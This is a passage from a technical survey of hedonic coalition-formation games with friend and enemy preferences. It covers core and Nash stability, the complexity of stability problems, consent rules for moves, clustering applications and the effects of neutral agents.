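2. Propose the partition into these 100 teams of nine.
3. Since everyone has eight friends in their team, a blocking team must be a clique of at least ten. A companion has only eight friends in the whole game, so it cannot be a member.
4. A blocking team therefore exists exactly when ten of the original 100 people are all linked.

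If no such ten people exist, everyone is in the best team they could have, so no set even weakly blocks the partition. The construction shows that checking whether a partition is stable is coNP-complete for both the core and the strict core.

### When a replacement costs the others nothing

In the three-person chain, {B,C} weakly blocks the partition {A,B}, {C}, as it does under equal weights, because C gains and B has one friend either way. Likewise, {A,B} weakly blocks {A}, {B,C}. The team of all three is strictly core stable under the other two rules, but here A and C would both leave it because they are enemies. No other partition is strictly core stable either, so the strict core is empty, even though {A,B}, {C} and {A}, {B,C} are both core stable.

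More generally, Woeginger notes that agents in a row, where only neighbours are friends, have a strictly core-stable partition only if their number is even. The same holds for a ring of four or more. The largest team without an enemy is a pair, so if the number of agents is odd, someone is always left alone. That agent can take a neighbour from its partner without making that neighbour worse off.

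Durand and colleagues turn this idea into a test that works for any enemies-first game. It first sorts the agents into levels.

1. Find the size k of the largest clique, and put every agent who belongs to some clique of that size into level k.
2. Remove all of these agents at once, and repeat with those who remain.
3. A strictly core-stable partition exists exactly when each level k can divide into cliques of k agents.

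Suppose an agent in the top level is in a team of fewer than k. This agent belongs to some clique of size k and would gain if that clique formed a team. The other members would not lose, since none of them can do better than a team of size k, so the clique weakly blocks the partition. Everyone in the top level must therefore be in a team of size k. The agents in the lower levels can then team up only with each other, and the same argument applies to the next level down.

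In the game with seven agents, A, B, C and D make up level 4, and E, F and G make up level 2. Three agents cannot divide into pairs, so the strict core is empty. Even when the agents in a level can be divided evenly, a nonempty strict core is not guaranteed. If one agent has three friends who are all enemies of one another, all four are in level 2, but only one of the three can be paired with their shared friend.

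Woeginger also defines a more demanding ideal, calling a partition wonderfully stable if every agent's team is the largest clique that agent could belong to. Suppose A, B and C are mutual friends, and D's only friend is C. The partition {A,B,C}, {D} is strictly core stable, because C would lose by leaving with D. It is not wonderfully stable, because D's best team is {C,D}.

Rey, Rothe, Schadrack and Schend proved in 2016 that deciding whether a strictly core-stable partition exists is DP-hard, which means it is probably harder than an NP-complete problem. DP contains questions whose answer is "yes" if an NP condition and a coNP condition both hold. An example is whether the largest clique in a network has exactly ten members, which requires that a clique of ten exists and that a clique of eleven does not.

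Woeginger wrote that he would not be surprised if the problem turned out to be complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, like the general additive case. The test with levels makes this very unlikely. With n agents, it requires answers to at most n² NP questions about cliques and n NP questions about dividing a level into cliques. The problem is therefore in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it got instant answers to NP questions. Most researchers believe that this class is smaller than the second level. The problem's exact difficulty lies somewhere between DP and Δ₂ᵖ.

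### Bottom refuseness

Top responsiveness, which explains the friends-first result, is based on the best part of each group. In 2010 Suzuki and Sung introduced a mirror image of it, bottom refuseness, which is based on the worst part. Aziz and Brandl call it bottom responsiveness. For any group S that contains agent i, a worst part of S is a team that i would least like to form from members of S, and there may be several. Agent i's preferences satisfy bottom refuseness if two things hold.

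- If every worst part of S is better than every worst part of T, then i prefers S to T.
- If S and T share a worst part and S is at least as large as T, then i likes S at least as much as T.

For an enemies-first agent, the worst part of a group is the agent together with all its enemies in the group. All groups without enemies therefore have the same worst part, the agent alone, so the agent compares them by size.

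The condition also covers some preferences that are not additively separable. Suppose a researcher likes two rivals equally and prefers working with either one to working alone, but prefers working alone to working with both. Additive values cannot represent these preferences, because two rivals with positive values would be worth more together than either one. The preferences still satisfy both requirements of the condition. The worst part of each pair is the researcher alone, and the worst part of the group of three is the whole group.

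Suzuki and Sung proved that a core-stable partition always exists under bottom refuseness, using their Bottom Avoiding Algorithm. Aziz and Brandl proved it without the algorithm. They list a partition's team sizes from largest to smallest and compare two lists by the first number that differs, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. For example, if the seven agents start from {A,B,C}, {D,E,F}, {G}, the list is 3, 3, 1. When D joins A, B and C, it becomes 4, 2, 1. E and F lose a friend, but the new list ranks higher because 4 is greater than 3. Agents only move to larger teams, so every move raises the list, and the moves must end.

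This argument proves more than core stability. Aziz and Brandl prove that some partition withstands even simultaneous moves by several agents, to new or existing teams, in which every mover gains and nobody in the teams they join loses. They call such a partition strongly individually stable. When all enemies-first relations are mutual, some partition withstands these group moves even if the movers don't need consent. The teams they join would consent anyway, because anyone who has no enemies in a team is a friend of all its members. Neither result extends to moves in which some agents only break even, since the strict core can be empty.

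### Which restrictions make the problem easier

Finding a core-stable partition and checking either kind of core stability can all be reduced to finding cliques. To check core stability, for example, Durand and colleagues go through the given teams from largest to smallest. At each team, they look for a clique with one more member than that team, drawn from the agents in that team and the teams still to come. If there is one, it blocks the partition. These problems are therefore easy whenever cliques are easy to find.

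One such case is a festival where each volunteer is present for a single stretch of time, and two volunteers can work together exactly when their stretches overlap. If every two people in a group overlap, the last to arrive does so before the first one leaves, so they are all present at once. The largest clique is therefore everyone present at the busiest moment. Durand and colleagues show that all the problems, including deciding whether a strictly core-stable partition exists, can be solved in polynomial time when either the friendships or the enmities follow this pattern.

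They then study games in which some feature is small. In the table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and "hard" means NP-hard or, for checking, coNP-complete.

| What is small | Finding a core-stable partition | Checking core or strict core stability | Deciding whether a strictly core-stable partition exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treewidth of the friendships or enmities | fixed-parameter tractable | fixed-parameter tractable | fixed-parameter tractable |
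| Friends per agent | fixed-parameter tractable | fixed-parameter tractable | easy up to 3, hard from 4 |
| Enemies per agent | easy up to 2, hard from 3 | easy up to 2, hard from 8 (core) or 16 (strict core) | easy up to 2, hard from 6 |
| Size of the largest team | easy for each fixed size | easy for each fixed size | easy up to 2, hard from 3 |
| Number of teams | easy up to 2, hard from 3 | easy up to 2, hard from 3 | easy up to 2, hard from 3 |

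A limit on friends makes cliques easier to find because every clique that contains a given agent consists of that agent and some of its friends. If nobody has more than ten friends, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets to try per agent. With 1,000 agents, the algorithm tries at most about a million sets for each team it forms.

A limit on enemies has the opposite effect and forces at least one team to be large. If nobody has more than three enemies, a core-stable partition has at most four teams. With five, a member of the smallest team would have no enemies in at least one of the other four, whose members would welcome the newcomer. Among 1,000 people, the largest team therefore has at least 250 members, too many to find by checking every possible set. Finding the largest group with no enemies in it is NP-hard even if everyone has exactly three enemies.

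If nobody has more than two enemies, linking each pair of enemies produces only rows and rings, and taking every other agent along each one gives a largest clique. An agent without enemies counts as a row of one. Durand and colleagues show that a strictly core-stable partition then exists in exactly three cases: there are only rings of three, there are only rows with an odd number of agents, or every row and ring has an even number of agents. The three-person chain fits none of these, since A and C form a row of two and B is a row of one.

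Deciding whether a strictly core-stable partition exists remains hard even when agents have few friends. Suppose everyone belongs to at least one trio of mutual friends and no four people are all friends with one another. A strictly core-stable partition then exists exactly when the whole population can divide into such trios with nobody left over. Deciding whether it can is NP-complete, even if nobody has more than four friends.

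Treewidth is the only feature in the table that makes all the problems fixed-parameter tractable. It measures how close a graph is to a tree, which has treewidth 1. A graph has treewidth at most t if one can arrange overlapping sets of at most t + 1 agents in a tree so that every agent is in some set, any two agents joined by a line share a set, and the sets containing any one agent form a connected part of the tree. Every clique lies within one of these sets, so if the friendship graph has treewidth t, one can find a largest clique by checking the at most 2ᵗ⁺¹ subsets of each set.

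When the graph of enmities has small treewidth, cliques can be very large, and the algorithm for the strict core uses colourings instead. Dividing a level into teams without enemies is the same as colouring its agents so that no two enemies share a colour.

1. A graph of treewidth t never needs more than t + 1 colours.
2. If a level has m agents, some colour therefore covers at least m/(t + 1) of them, and these agents form a clique.
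3. The largest clique in level k has k members, so k is at least m/(t + 1).
4. The level must therefore divide into m/k teams, which is at most t + 1.

The algorithm only has to decide whether m/k colours are enough, which is fast when both the treewidth and the number of colours are small. These results assume that every two agents are either friends or enemies. With neutral agents, a core-stable partition may not exist.

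### The two priority rules on the same graph

A clique of mutual friends is strongly connected, so it lies within a single strongly connected component. Each team in an enemies-first core-stable partition is therefore part of a team that the friends-first algorithm would form. The difference in size can be extreme, as in the example of four groups of 100 people.

| Who is friends with whom | Friends-first algorithm | Enemies-first algorithm |
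|---|---|---|
| Each person in a circle likes only the next | one team of 100 | 100 people alone |
| Neighbours in a circle are mutual friends | one team of 100 | between 34 and 50 pairs, and the rest alone |
| Two departments of 50 mutual friends, with one friendship between them | one team of 100 | two teams of 50 |
| All are mutual friends except for one pair | one team of 100 | a team of 99 and one person alone |

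The enemies-first partition seems more sensible for the two departments, but the friends-first partition seems more sensible in the last row. There, two people who dislike each other stay on the same team because each has 98 friends on it. Under enemies-first preferences, one of them ends up alone. If friends and enemies counted equally, that person would gain 97 by joining the team. The strict core is empty here too, because the excluded person could take the enemy's place without making the other 98 worse off.

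Stable partitions are easier to find under friends-first preferences, where an algorithm takes linear time, than under enemies-first preferences, where finding even a core-stable partition is NP-hard. This advantage disappears when the task is to check whether a proposed partition is stable, which Chen and colleagues showed is coNP-complete under both rules.

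## Teams that change one member at a time

Core stability concerns groups that leave together to form a new team, but many real changes involve only one person, as when an employee changes firms. In *Enemies and Friends in Hedonic Games*, Dimitrov and Sung (2004) proved that an individually stable partition always exists under either of the two priority rules, and that a Nash-stable one also exists if all friendships are mutual.

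### When a team can refuse newcomers

Under friends-first preferences, the partition into strongly connected components has both properties. It is strictly core stable and therefore individually stable.

If friendships are mutual, each component contains all its members' friends, so no agent has a reason to move, whether or not it needs consent. *Top Responsiveness and Nash Stability in Coalition Formation Games* (Dimitrov and Sung, 2006) extends this result to every top-responsive game in which i belongs to j's best part of a group exactly when j belongs to i's.

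Aziz and Brandl proved the stronger result that, in these games, even several agents moving at once, to new or existing teams, cannot make one mover better off without making another worse off. In the friends-first case, an agent who gains must keep all its friends and lose some enemies, so it is separated from some old teammates. Since friendships connect the whole old team, at least one pair of friends must also be separated. At least one of the two must have moved, and it now has fewer friends on its team than before.

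For enemies-first preferences, the earlier argument that moves must end also gives a limit on their number. If everyone starts alone, teammates are always mutual friends. Agents only move to larger teams, so every move increases the number of pairs who are teammates. There can therefore be at most as many moves as there are pairs of mutual friends.

Individually stable partitions are thus easy to find under this rule, although finding a core-stable one is NP-hard. In the example of three couples whose A's are all friends, the moves may end with each couple in its own team, because individual stability doesn't require anyone to look for larger cliques.

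### One-sided friendships

The two-agent chase shows why Nash stability requires mutual friendships. Dimitrov and Sung's 2006 paper has a three-player version in which players 1 and 2 like nobody and player 3 likes both. Players 1 and 2 will leave any team to be alone, and player 3 will always join one of them.

Under friends-first preferences, a single team of everybody is Nash stable if every agent has at least one friend. An agent's only possible move is to leave and be alone, which means giving up at least one friend, worth n, to escape at most n − 2 enemies. A Nash-stable partition can therefore fail to exist only if some agent has no friends.

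A Nash stable team can keep agents with someone they dislike. In an earlier example, P likes Q but dislikes R, while Q and R like each other and dislike P. The team of all three is Nash stable because neither Q nor R can leave P without losing the other. It is not core stable, since Q and R would leave together.

An agent without friends is alone in every Nash-stable partition. Anyone who likes that agent could join it and have one friend and no enemies, so they must already be in a team they like at least as much. If the arrows of friendship form no loops, a Nash-stable partition exists only when nobody has any friends. If anyone does, there is an agent who has friends, all of whom have no friends themselves. Those friends would each be alone, so the agent would want to join one of them.

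Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023) prove in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that, with loops, deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete. They again reduce from exact cover by 3-sets.

For each triple, they create three agents who are mutual friends, one for each of its elements. An element in m triples therefore has m copies. It also gets m − 1 companions, who are mutual friends with all its copies, and two watchers. The first watcher likes the second and all the copies. The second likes only the first and a recluse, who likes no one but is also liked by the companions.

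1. The recluse is always alone. The second watcher must be in a pair with the first, or it would join the recluse.
2. If two copies of an element were in the same team, the first watcher would leave its partner to join them. All copies of an element must therefore be in different teams.
3. A companion can thus be with only one copy. The two must form a pair, or the companion would join the recluse. The companions take all but one of the element's copies.
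4. The remaining copy would join another member of its triple wherever it could find one. Once two members of a triple are together, the third wants to join them, even if it has to leave a companion. So a triple's members must either all be together or all be with companions.

Each element belongs to exactly one of the triples that stay together. For the triples abc, cde and def, the stable partition keeps the members of abc together and the members of def together, while each of the three members of cde pairs up with a companion.

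A similar proof covers equal-weight and enemies-first preferences. Chen and colleagues show that the friends-first problem stays NP-complete when the friendship graph is planar and each agent has only a few arrows. It also stays NP-complete when removing a fixed number of arrows would break all loops, but it can be solved in polynomial time if removing two is enough.

### Who has to agree to a move

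The European Union and NATO admit a new member only if all existing members agree. Unanimous agreement would be impractical for many smaller groups, and some groups may have a say in who leaves. Brandt and colleagues compare eight rules for who has to agree. Their study includes results that Bullinger first published in *Boundaries to Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*.

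When there is a vote, agents who like the mover vote to have it on their team, and agents who dislike it vote against. A tie allows the move. In the table, "always" means that a stable partition always exists and can be found in polynomial time. "Hard" means that a stable partition may not exist and that deciding whether one does is NP-complete.

| Who must agree to a move | Equal weight | Friends first | Enemies first | Any values |
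|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Nash stability) | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Everyone in the new team (individual stability) | always | always | always | hard |
| Everyone in the old team (contractual Nash stability) | always | always | always | hard |
| Everyone in both teams (contractual individual stability) | always | always | always | always |
| A majority of the new team | hard | always | hard | hard |
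| A majority of the old team | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| A majority of each team | always | always | always | hard |
| A majority of both teams counted together | always | always | always | hard |

In the two-agent chase, either team's consent is enough to stop the moves.

### The Deviation Lemma

Every move raises total utility when relations are mutual, but a move can lower it when friendships are one-sided. Suppose an agent under equal weights is in a team with two friends and three enemies, all five of whom like it. If it leaves to be alone, it gains 1, but its old teammates lose a total of 5. Moves like this cannot go on forever, though, because each one splits up five pairs of teammates, and eventually no pairs are left.

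Brandt and colleagues turn this idea into what they call the Deviation Lemma. Take any sequence of moves by single agents. For each move, let a be the size of the mover's old team and b the size of its new one, both including the mover. Then

the sum of (b − a) over all moves = ½ × (S at the end − S at the start),

where S adds up, over all agents, the size of the team each one is in.

The mover loses a − 1 teammates and gains b − 1, so the number of teammate pairs changes by b − a. S counts each pair twice and each agent once, so the number of pairs changes by half the change in S. For example, suppose A, B and C are together and D is alone. If A, B and C join D one at a time, in that order, b − a is −1, then 1, then 3, which add up to 3. S rises from 10 to 16, and half of that rise is also 3.

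The number of pairs is always between 0 and n(n − 1)/2, so the sum can't fall below −n(n − 1)/2, however many moves there are. This is enough to prove that, under equal weights, the moves end if the new team can refuse newcomers.

1. The mover gains at least 1.
2. Everyone in the new team likes the mover, since anyone who didn't would have refused, so these b − 1 agents gain 1 each.
3. The a − 1 agents in the old team lose at most 1 each.
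4. Total utility therefore changes by at least 1 + (b − a). After k moves, it has risen by at least k − n(n − 1)/2.
5. Total utility always lies between −n(n − 1) and n(n − 1), so it can't rise by more than 2n(n − 1). Thus k is at most 5n(n − 1)/2.

With ten agents, this allows at most 225 moves. The same argument gives limits of 1,440 under friends-first preferences and 1,035 under enemies-first preferences. The argument also works in reverse if the old team must agree to the move, because then only members of the new team can lose from it. Step 2 fails if agents can be neutral, since a neutral member may accept a newcomer without gaining anything.

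If both teams vote together under equal weights, the proof doesn't need the lemma. Agents who vote for the move each gain 1, and agents who vote against it each lose 1. A move that passes therefore doesn't lower the other agents' total utility, and the mover gains, so total utility rises with each move.

These proofs work from any starting partition, so the agents can reach a stable partition by themselves, without needing someone who knows all their preferences to assign them to teams.

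### Where majority votes fail

If only one of the two teams votes, there may be no stable partition. Suppose a majority of the new team must agree to a move, and four people put avoiding enemies first. Ann dislikes Bob, and Carl dislikes Dora, but Bob likes Ann and Dora likes Carl. Both people in every other pair like each other.

Ann will not stay in a team with Bob. If she has one teammate, that person likes Bob, so the vote on admitting him is a tie and he can join. He wants to join because he would have two friends there and can have at most one elsewhere. Ann must therefore be alone in any stable partition, and Carl must be too, for the same reason. But Ann and Carl like each other, so one of them would join the other.

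If only the old team votes, four agents are again enough for a counterexample under enemies-first preferences. Each agent likes those with higher numbers and dislikes those with lower ones. In a team of three or more, the member with the second-lowest number has an enemy and wants to leave. Only one teammate likes it and at least one dislikes it, so it can go. If two agents are alone, the one with the lower number joins the other. The only other case is two pairs, where agent 1 leaves its partner, who dislikes it, and joins the other pair.

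Under friends-first preferences, if everyone starts in one team and the new team votes on each move, the process stops after at most n moves. Agents leave the starting team only when they have no friends left in it, and they never want to return, since that team only gets smaller. Two agents who have left can't form a team either. The one who left first dislikes the other, who was still in the team at the time, so it will neither join the other nor let the other in.

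Requiring a vote by the old team does not guarantee a stable partition even here. Brandt and colleagues give an example with sixteen agents: three rings of five, in which each agent likes the next, and a recluse. One member of each ring also likes the recluse, and so is torn between the recluse and its ring. If no agent has more than one friend, however, a stable partition always exists.

Counterexamples were much harder to find for equal weights. The smallest that Brandt and colleagues could construct have 23 agents if the old team votes and 183 if the new team votes. Each is also a building block in the proof that the corresponding problem is NP-complete. These results concern the worst case, so stable partitions may still exist in most games that arise in practice.

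When values are arbitrary, a stable partition may not exist even if an agent needs the unanimous consent of its old team to leave, and Bullinger proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. In the basic counterexample, three admirers each value a fourth agent at 1. The fourth agent dislikes all of them but can't leave a team that contains an admirer, because the admirer would refuse consent. Admirer 1 is indifferent to admirer 2 but dislikes admirer 3, admirer 2 is indifferent to 3 but dislikes 1, and admirer 3 is indifferent to 1 but dislikes 2. If admirer 1 is with the fourth agent, admirer 3 joins them, and admirer 1 leaves because it dislikes 3. Admirer 2 then joins and 3 leaves, after which admirer 1 joins and 2 leaves, and the cycle repeats.

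### Sorting data into clusters

A joint vote by both teams can also help sort data into groups. *Clustering via Hedonic Games* (Csáji, Gundert and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) treats data points as agents. Similar points are friends, dissimilar ones are enemies, and pairs in between can be neutral. A partition is locally stable if no agent can gain from a move that more agents favour than oppose, counting the mover's own vote. It is locally popular if no move, including one the mover would not want, has more support than opposition.

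Their algorithms, LocStab and LocPop, start from any partition and make such moves until none remain. Both always stop because similarity is mutual. A new teammate who is the mover's friend votes for the move, and a friend it leaves behind votes against it. Enemies vote the other way. The other agents' votes for the move minus their votes against it therefore equal the change in the mover's number of friends minus enemies on its team, so a winning move never lowers the sum of friends minus enemies over all agents.

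Csáji and colleagues classified pairs of data points as friends or enemies by comparing the distance between them with the largest distance between any two points. In one setting, two points are friends if their distance is at most 25% of the largest, enemies if it is more than 35%, and neutral otherwise. In the other two settings, a single threshold of 20% or 40% separates friends from enemies, so no pair is neutral. The researchers tried all three rules for weighing friends against enemies.

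| Data | Size | Methods for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a karate club | 34 | Louvain, Leiden |
| Jazz musicians who played together | 198 | Louvain, Leiden |
| Machine-learning papers and their citations (Cora) | 2,708 | Louvain, Leiden |
| Random network of 25 groups | 250 | Louvain, Leiden |
| Measurements of iris flowers | 150 | k-means, DBSCAN |
| Images of breast tumours | 569 | k-means, DBSCAN |
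| Points in two half-moons | 300 | k-means, DBSCAN |
| Points in three overlapping circles | 300 | k-means, DBSCAN |

Louvain and Leiden search for groups with many links inside them and few between them. K-means sorts points around a chosen number of centres, and DBSCAN searches for dense regions.

One measure was the Rand index, the share of all pairs of points that a method correctly puts together or apart. On this measure, LocPop did about 50% better than Louvain and Leiden on the karate club and about 10% better on the random network. It mostly did better than DBSCAN. It matched or beat k-means, with a lead of up to 20% on the irises and circles when judged by how compact and well separated the clusters were. The algorithms took seconds, except on Cora, where they took three to five minutes.

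The result for the random network is weak evidence. Only 1,125 of its 31,125 pairs belong to the same group, so a method that put every point in its own group would score 96%. The groups are also hard to detect. Two points have a 20% chance of a link if they are in the same group and a 5% chance if they aren't, so a typical point has about two links inside its group and twelve outside. LocPop's results also depended heavily on the choice of thresholds, while k-means and DBSCAN ran with their initial settings.

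### When agents change their minds

Moves may also change agents' opinions of each other. Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann (2022), in *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation*, study resentful agents, who think less of anyone who leaves them, and appreciative agents, who think more of anyone who joins them. Either tendency would end the two-agent chase, because B would eventually resent A too much to follow it, or A would come to value B enough to stay. Resentment guarantees that moves end in all the cases they consider, as long as nobody moves to a team that is worse than being alone, while appreciation is usually not enough to guarantee this.

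Opinions can also change for outside reasons. If two members of a stable team fall out, reorganising everybody may be disruptive, so the aim is to restore stability by moving as few agents as possible. *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation* (Frank, Novaković and Romen, 2026) studies this problem when a single relation changes.

If all relations are mutual and nobody is neutral, a nearby stable partition is much easier to find when agents need their old team's consent to leave. If both teams must agree to a move, moving three agents is always enough to reach a stable partition. If only the old team must agree, four are enough under any of the three rules for weighing friends against enemies. In both cases, an algorithm can find the nearest stable partition in polynomial time. If no consent is needed (Nash stability) or only the new team must agree (individual stability),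 deciding whether a stable partition exists within a given number of moves is NP-complete. One teammate who likes an agent can keep it in place when the old team must agree, but when only the new team must agree, the agent stays only if someone objects in every team it would like to join.

Four moves can be necessary when weights are equal and only the old team must consent. Suppose agents 0, 4 and 5 are each friends with 1, 2 and 3, agents 6 and 7 are friends, and all other pairs are enemies. Agents 4 and 5 are each alone, and the other six form a team. Joining that team would give either of them three friends and three enemies, so neither has a reason to join. If 6 and 7 fall out, neither has a friend left, so both leave. Agents 4 and 5 then both gain by joining.

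When relations are one-sided, a single change of mind can affect almost everyone. Suppose 100 agents with equal weights stand in a circle and each likes only the next. If agents need their old team's consent to move, one team of all 100 is stable, because each agent is liked by a teammate who would block the move. If one agent stops liking the next, every stable partition consists of teams of at most three, so at least 97 agents have to move.

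Neutral agents make it hard to find the nearest stable partition under all four kinds of consent. In one of Frank and colleagues' proofs, many agents like a host but stay away because they dislike one of the host's guests. The host and that guest fall out, and the guest leaves. The others now want to join the host, unless someone else they dislike takes the guest's place. Finding the fewest agents who could keep them all away is the set cover problem. This is the problem of finding the smallest collection of sets that together contain every element, and it is NP-hard.

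If relations are mutual and every value is 1, 0 or −1, agents can restore stability with an average of at most two moves per change over a long series of changes, under any of the four kinds of consent. Let P again be the sum of the values of all pairs of teammates. When two friends become enemies, P falls by at most 2, and every selfish move raises it by at least 1. A particular change may still require many moves, but only if earlier changes required few.

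This no longer holds for Nash and individual stability if values can be of any size. In one example, two leaders each have a group of devoted followers, and everyone gets along except the leaders. The only stable partition has two camps while the leaders are bitter enemies, but puts everybody together if they become close friends. Each time the leaders change their minds, half of the agents have to move.

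### Limits on the number and size of teams

A division into teams is individually rational if no agent would rather be alone. Such a division is normally trivial to find, because every agent can be alone. Schierreich and Schlotter (2026), in *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games*, give the example of a summer camp with a fixed number of cabins, each of which needs a certain number of children. They ask whether the camp can assign the children so that none would rather be alone.

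Under enemies-first preferences, no cabin may contain two children if either dislikes the other. This is again a graph-colouring problem, with one colour for each cabin. With two cabins, it takes polynomial time to solve, because placing one child determines where that child's enemies must go, then where their enemies must go, and so on. With three cabins, it is NP-complete, even if every child has exactly four enemies.

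Friends-first children accept any cabin in which they have a friend or no enemies. The task is NP-complete with just two cabins, even if all relations are mutual and nobody has more than eight friends. Placing a child no longer determines where its enemies go, because an enemy will accept the same cabin if it has a friend there.

When relations are mutual and only the number of cabins is fixed, the problem's difficulty depends on how many children have enemies but no friends. It can be solved in polynomial time if there are no such children and is NP-complete if there are two. The case of one is open. If the size of each cabin is also fixed, the problem is easy when cabins hold at most two children but NP-hard when they can hold three.

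Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues (2026) had already studied the same kinds of limits in *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games*, both for arbitrary additive values and for agents who care about the average value of their team's members. Their algorithms are fast only when the values are small. Schierreich and Schlotter point out that this is a problem for both priority rules, because some values grow with the number of agents.

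Schierreich and Schlotter mention a recent model by Bullinger and colleagues with global limits on team size. A maximum size only rules out some moves, so if every series of moves must end when there is no maximum, every series must also end when there is one. Therefore, under each of the three rules without neutral agents, some partition within the limit is individually stable, meaning that no permitted move remains.

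Nash stability is more fragile. Suppose there are three friends-first agents, and agent 1 likes only 2, 2 likes only 3, and 3 likes only 1. Without a limit on team size, the team of all three is Nash stable. If teams can have at most two members, no partition is Nash stable. When 1 and 2 are together, 2 leaves to join 3, then 3 leaves to join 1, and then 1 leaves to join 2, which brings back the first partition. If newcomers also need consent, all three stay alone, because each dislikes the agent who wants to join it.

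## Neutral agents, strangers and agents who care how their friends fare

So far, nearly every agent has been either a friend or an enemy, but in most large groups, people have no strong opinion about most of the others. Durand and colleagues give the example of students forming study groups. A student can't work with anyone whose timetable clashes with theirs, wants to be with a few friends, and doesn't mind who else is in the group.

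A neutral agent is worth 0 to the agent judging it. *Core Stability in Hedonic Games among Friends and Enemies* (Ota, Barrot and colleagues, 2017) showed that neutral agents remove some of the guarantees that both priority rules offer and make stable partitions much harder to find, even though each agent then cares about fewer others.

### A neutral agent between two rivals

Their example for friends-first preferences has three agents. P and Q dislike each other and both like M, who is neutral towards both. Ota, Sakurai and Yokoo go through all five partitions in a shorter Japanese paper on the same model, *Proposing a new preference model and analysis of core stability*, and find a team that weakly blocks each one.

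| Partition | Weakly blocked by | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| {P}, {M}, {Q} | {P,M} | P gains a friend |
| {P,M}, {Q} | {M,Q} | Q gains a friend |
| {P}, {M,Q} | {P,M} | P gains a friend |
| {P,M,Q} | {P,M} | P loses an enemy |
| {P,Q}, {M} | {P,M} | P gains a friend and loses an enemy |

M never gains or loses anything, so either rival can always take M from the other. The strict core is therefore empty. When no agents are neutral, by contrast, the partition into strongly connected components is always strictly core stable.

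In the proof of that result, S is a weakly blocking set and V is the last component with a member in S. The first two steps still hold, so S must contain all of V, and the members of V have no friends in S outside V. The third step ruled out agents in S from outside V because they would be additional enemies for the members of V. That step fails here because V contains only M, who does not mind P.

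The components are still core stable, and the same fast algorithm finds them. The members of V keep the same friends in S and have at least as many enemies as before, so none of them gains. S therefore cannot block the partition in the ordinary sense, which would require all its members to be better off.

### Neutrals bring back the ring of five

Under enemies-first preferences, even the core can be empty when there are neutrals. Without neutrals, all members of a team with no enemies in it have the same number of friends there, so they agree on how good the team is, and forming the largest such team first gives a core-stable partition. This method no longer works with neutrals, because one member may have more friends in the team than another.

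Ota and colleagues use fifteen agents in five groups of three, arranged in a ring. Agents like the other two members of their own group and everyone in the next group. They like two members of the previous group and are neutral towards the third. They dislike everyone in the other two groups. If a group merges with the next one, its members have 2 + 3 = 5 friends, and the next group's members have 2 + 2 = 4. Each group therefore prefers merging with the next group to merging with the previous one, and prefers either to staying alone, like the agents in the earlier ring who valued their neighbours at 2 and 1.

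1. A stable partition cannot have a team with members from groups that are not neighbours, because they are enemies.
2. It cannot split a group. For example, suppose one member of group 1 leaves the other two and joins agents from group 2. Then nobody in group 1 has more than three friends and nobody in group 5 has more than four. Groups 5 and 1 would block the partition, because together they would have five and four. Ota and colleagues rule out the other ways of splitting a group with similar arguments.
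3. Two neighbouring groups that are each by themselves would merge. Since five is odd, exactly one group is by itself, say group 1. Group 5 is then with group 4, and its members have four friends. They would have five with group 1, whose members would go from two friends to four, so groups 5 and 1 block the partition.

Deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is as hard as for arbitrary additive values. The same is true of the strict core under both priority rules. The proof for the enemies-first strict core starts from a problem about a network whose people belong to pairs of groups. The problem is to decide whether, for every choice of one group from each pair, the chosen groups contain k people who are all linked to one another. The two layers of difficulty come from having to consider every choice of groups and,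 for each choice, search for k such people.

1. People who are linked are neutral towards each other, and all others are enemies. Extra agents keep one group of each pair busy, and the partition determines which.
2. A host is friends with everyone in the network but is in another team, with k − 1 friends. The host leaves that team if k of the available people are all linked.
3. If the host leaves, one of its old teammates is torn between two equally large groups of friends who are enemies of each other, like B in the three-person chain. No arrangement of these agents is strictly core stable.

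A strictly core-stable partition therefore exists exactly when the groups can be chosen so that no k available people are all linked to one another.

Durand and colleagues prove that, under enemies-first preferences, deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is NP-hard even if all relations are mutual, each agent has only a few friends and enemies, and teams must be small. The core can therefore be empty even when relations are mutual. They also study games whose agents fall into two classes, with everyone neutral towards their own class. Checking whether a given partition is core stable is still coNP-complete in these games, but they leave open how hard it is to decide whether one exists.

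Under friends-first preferences, mutual relations do make the components strictly core stable, with or without neutrals. Each component contains all its members' friends. A weakly blocking team would have to keep these friends together, so it would consist of whole components, and none of its members would have fewer enemies than before.

Neutral agents make it harder to check whether other friends-first partitions are core stable. Limiting the size of the partition's teams no longer makes this check easy, because a blocking team can grow without adding enemies. Chen and colleagues prove that the check is coNP-complete even if every team in the partition has at most three members and all relations are mutual.

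### People who like or dislike company

Few people are exactly indifferent to strangers. In *Unknown Agents in Friends Oriented Hedonic Games*, Barrot, Ota and colleagues (2019) distinguish extraverted agents, who slightly prefer more unknown agents in their team, from introverted ones, who slightly prefer fewer. Friends are still worth n and enemies −1, while an unknown agent is worth 1/n to an extravert and −1/n to an introvert. There are at most n − 1 unknown agents, so together they never outweigh a single friend or enemy.

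If all agents are introverted, the strict core is never empty. The third step of the proof works again, because adding any outsider makes the team slightly worse for the members of V.

If all agents are extraverted, even the core can be empty. Barrot and colleagues give an example with six agents, two of whom (5 and 5′) always act together, so it works like another ring of five. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each like the next agent, and agents 2, 3 and 4 each consider the previous one unknown. Agents 5 and 5′ like agent 1, to whom they are unknown. Agents 4, 5 and 5′ are unknown to one another, and all other relations are hostile. Agent 4 has no friends but prefers the pair to agent 3, because an extraverted agent prefers two unknown agents to one. Everyone therefore prefers the next position in the ring to the previous one, and somebody is always left over who can offer a neighbour a better team. Deciding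 whether a core-stable partition exists is again complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

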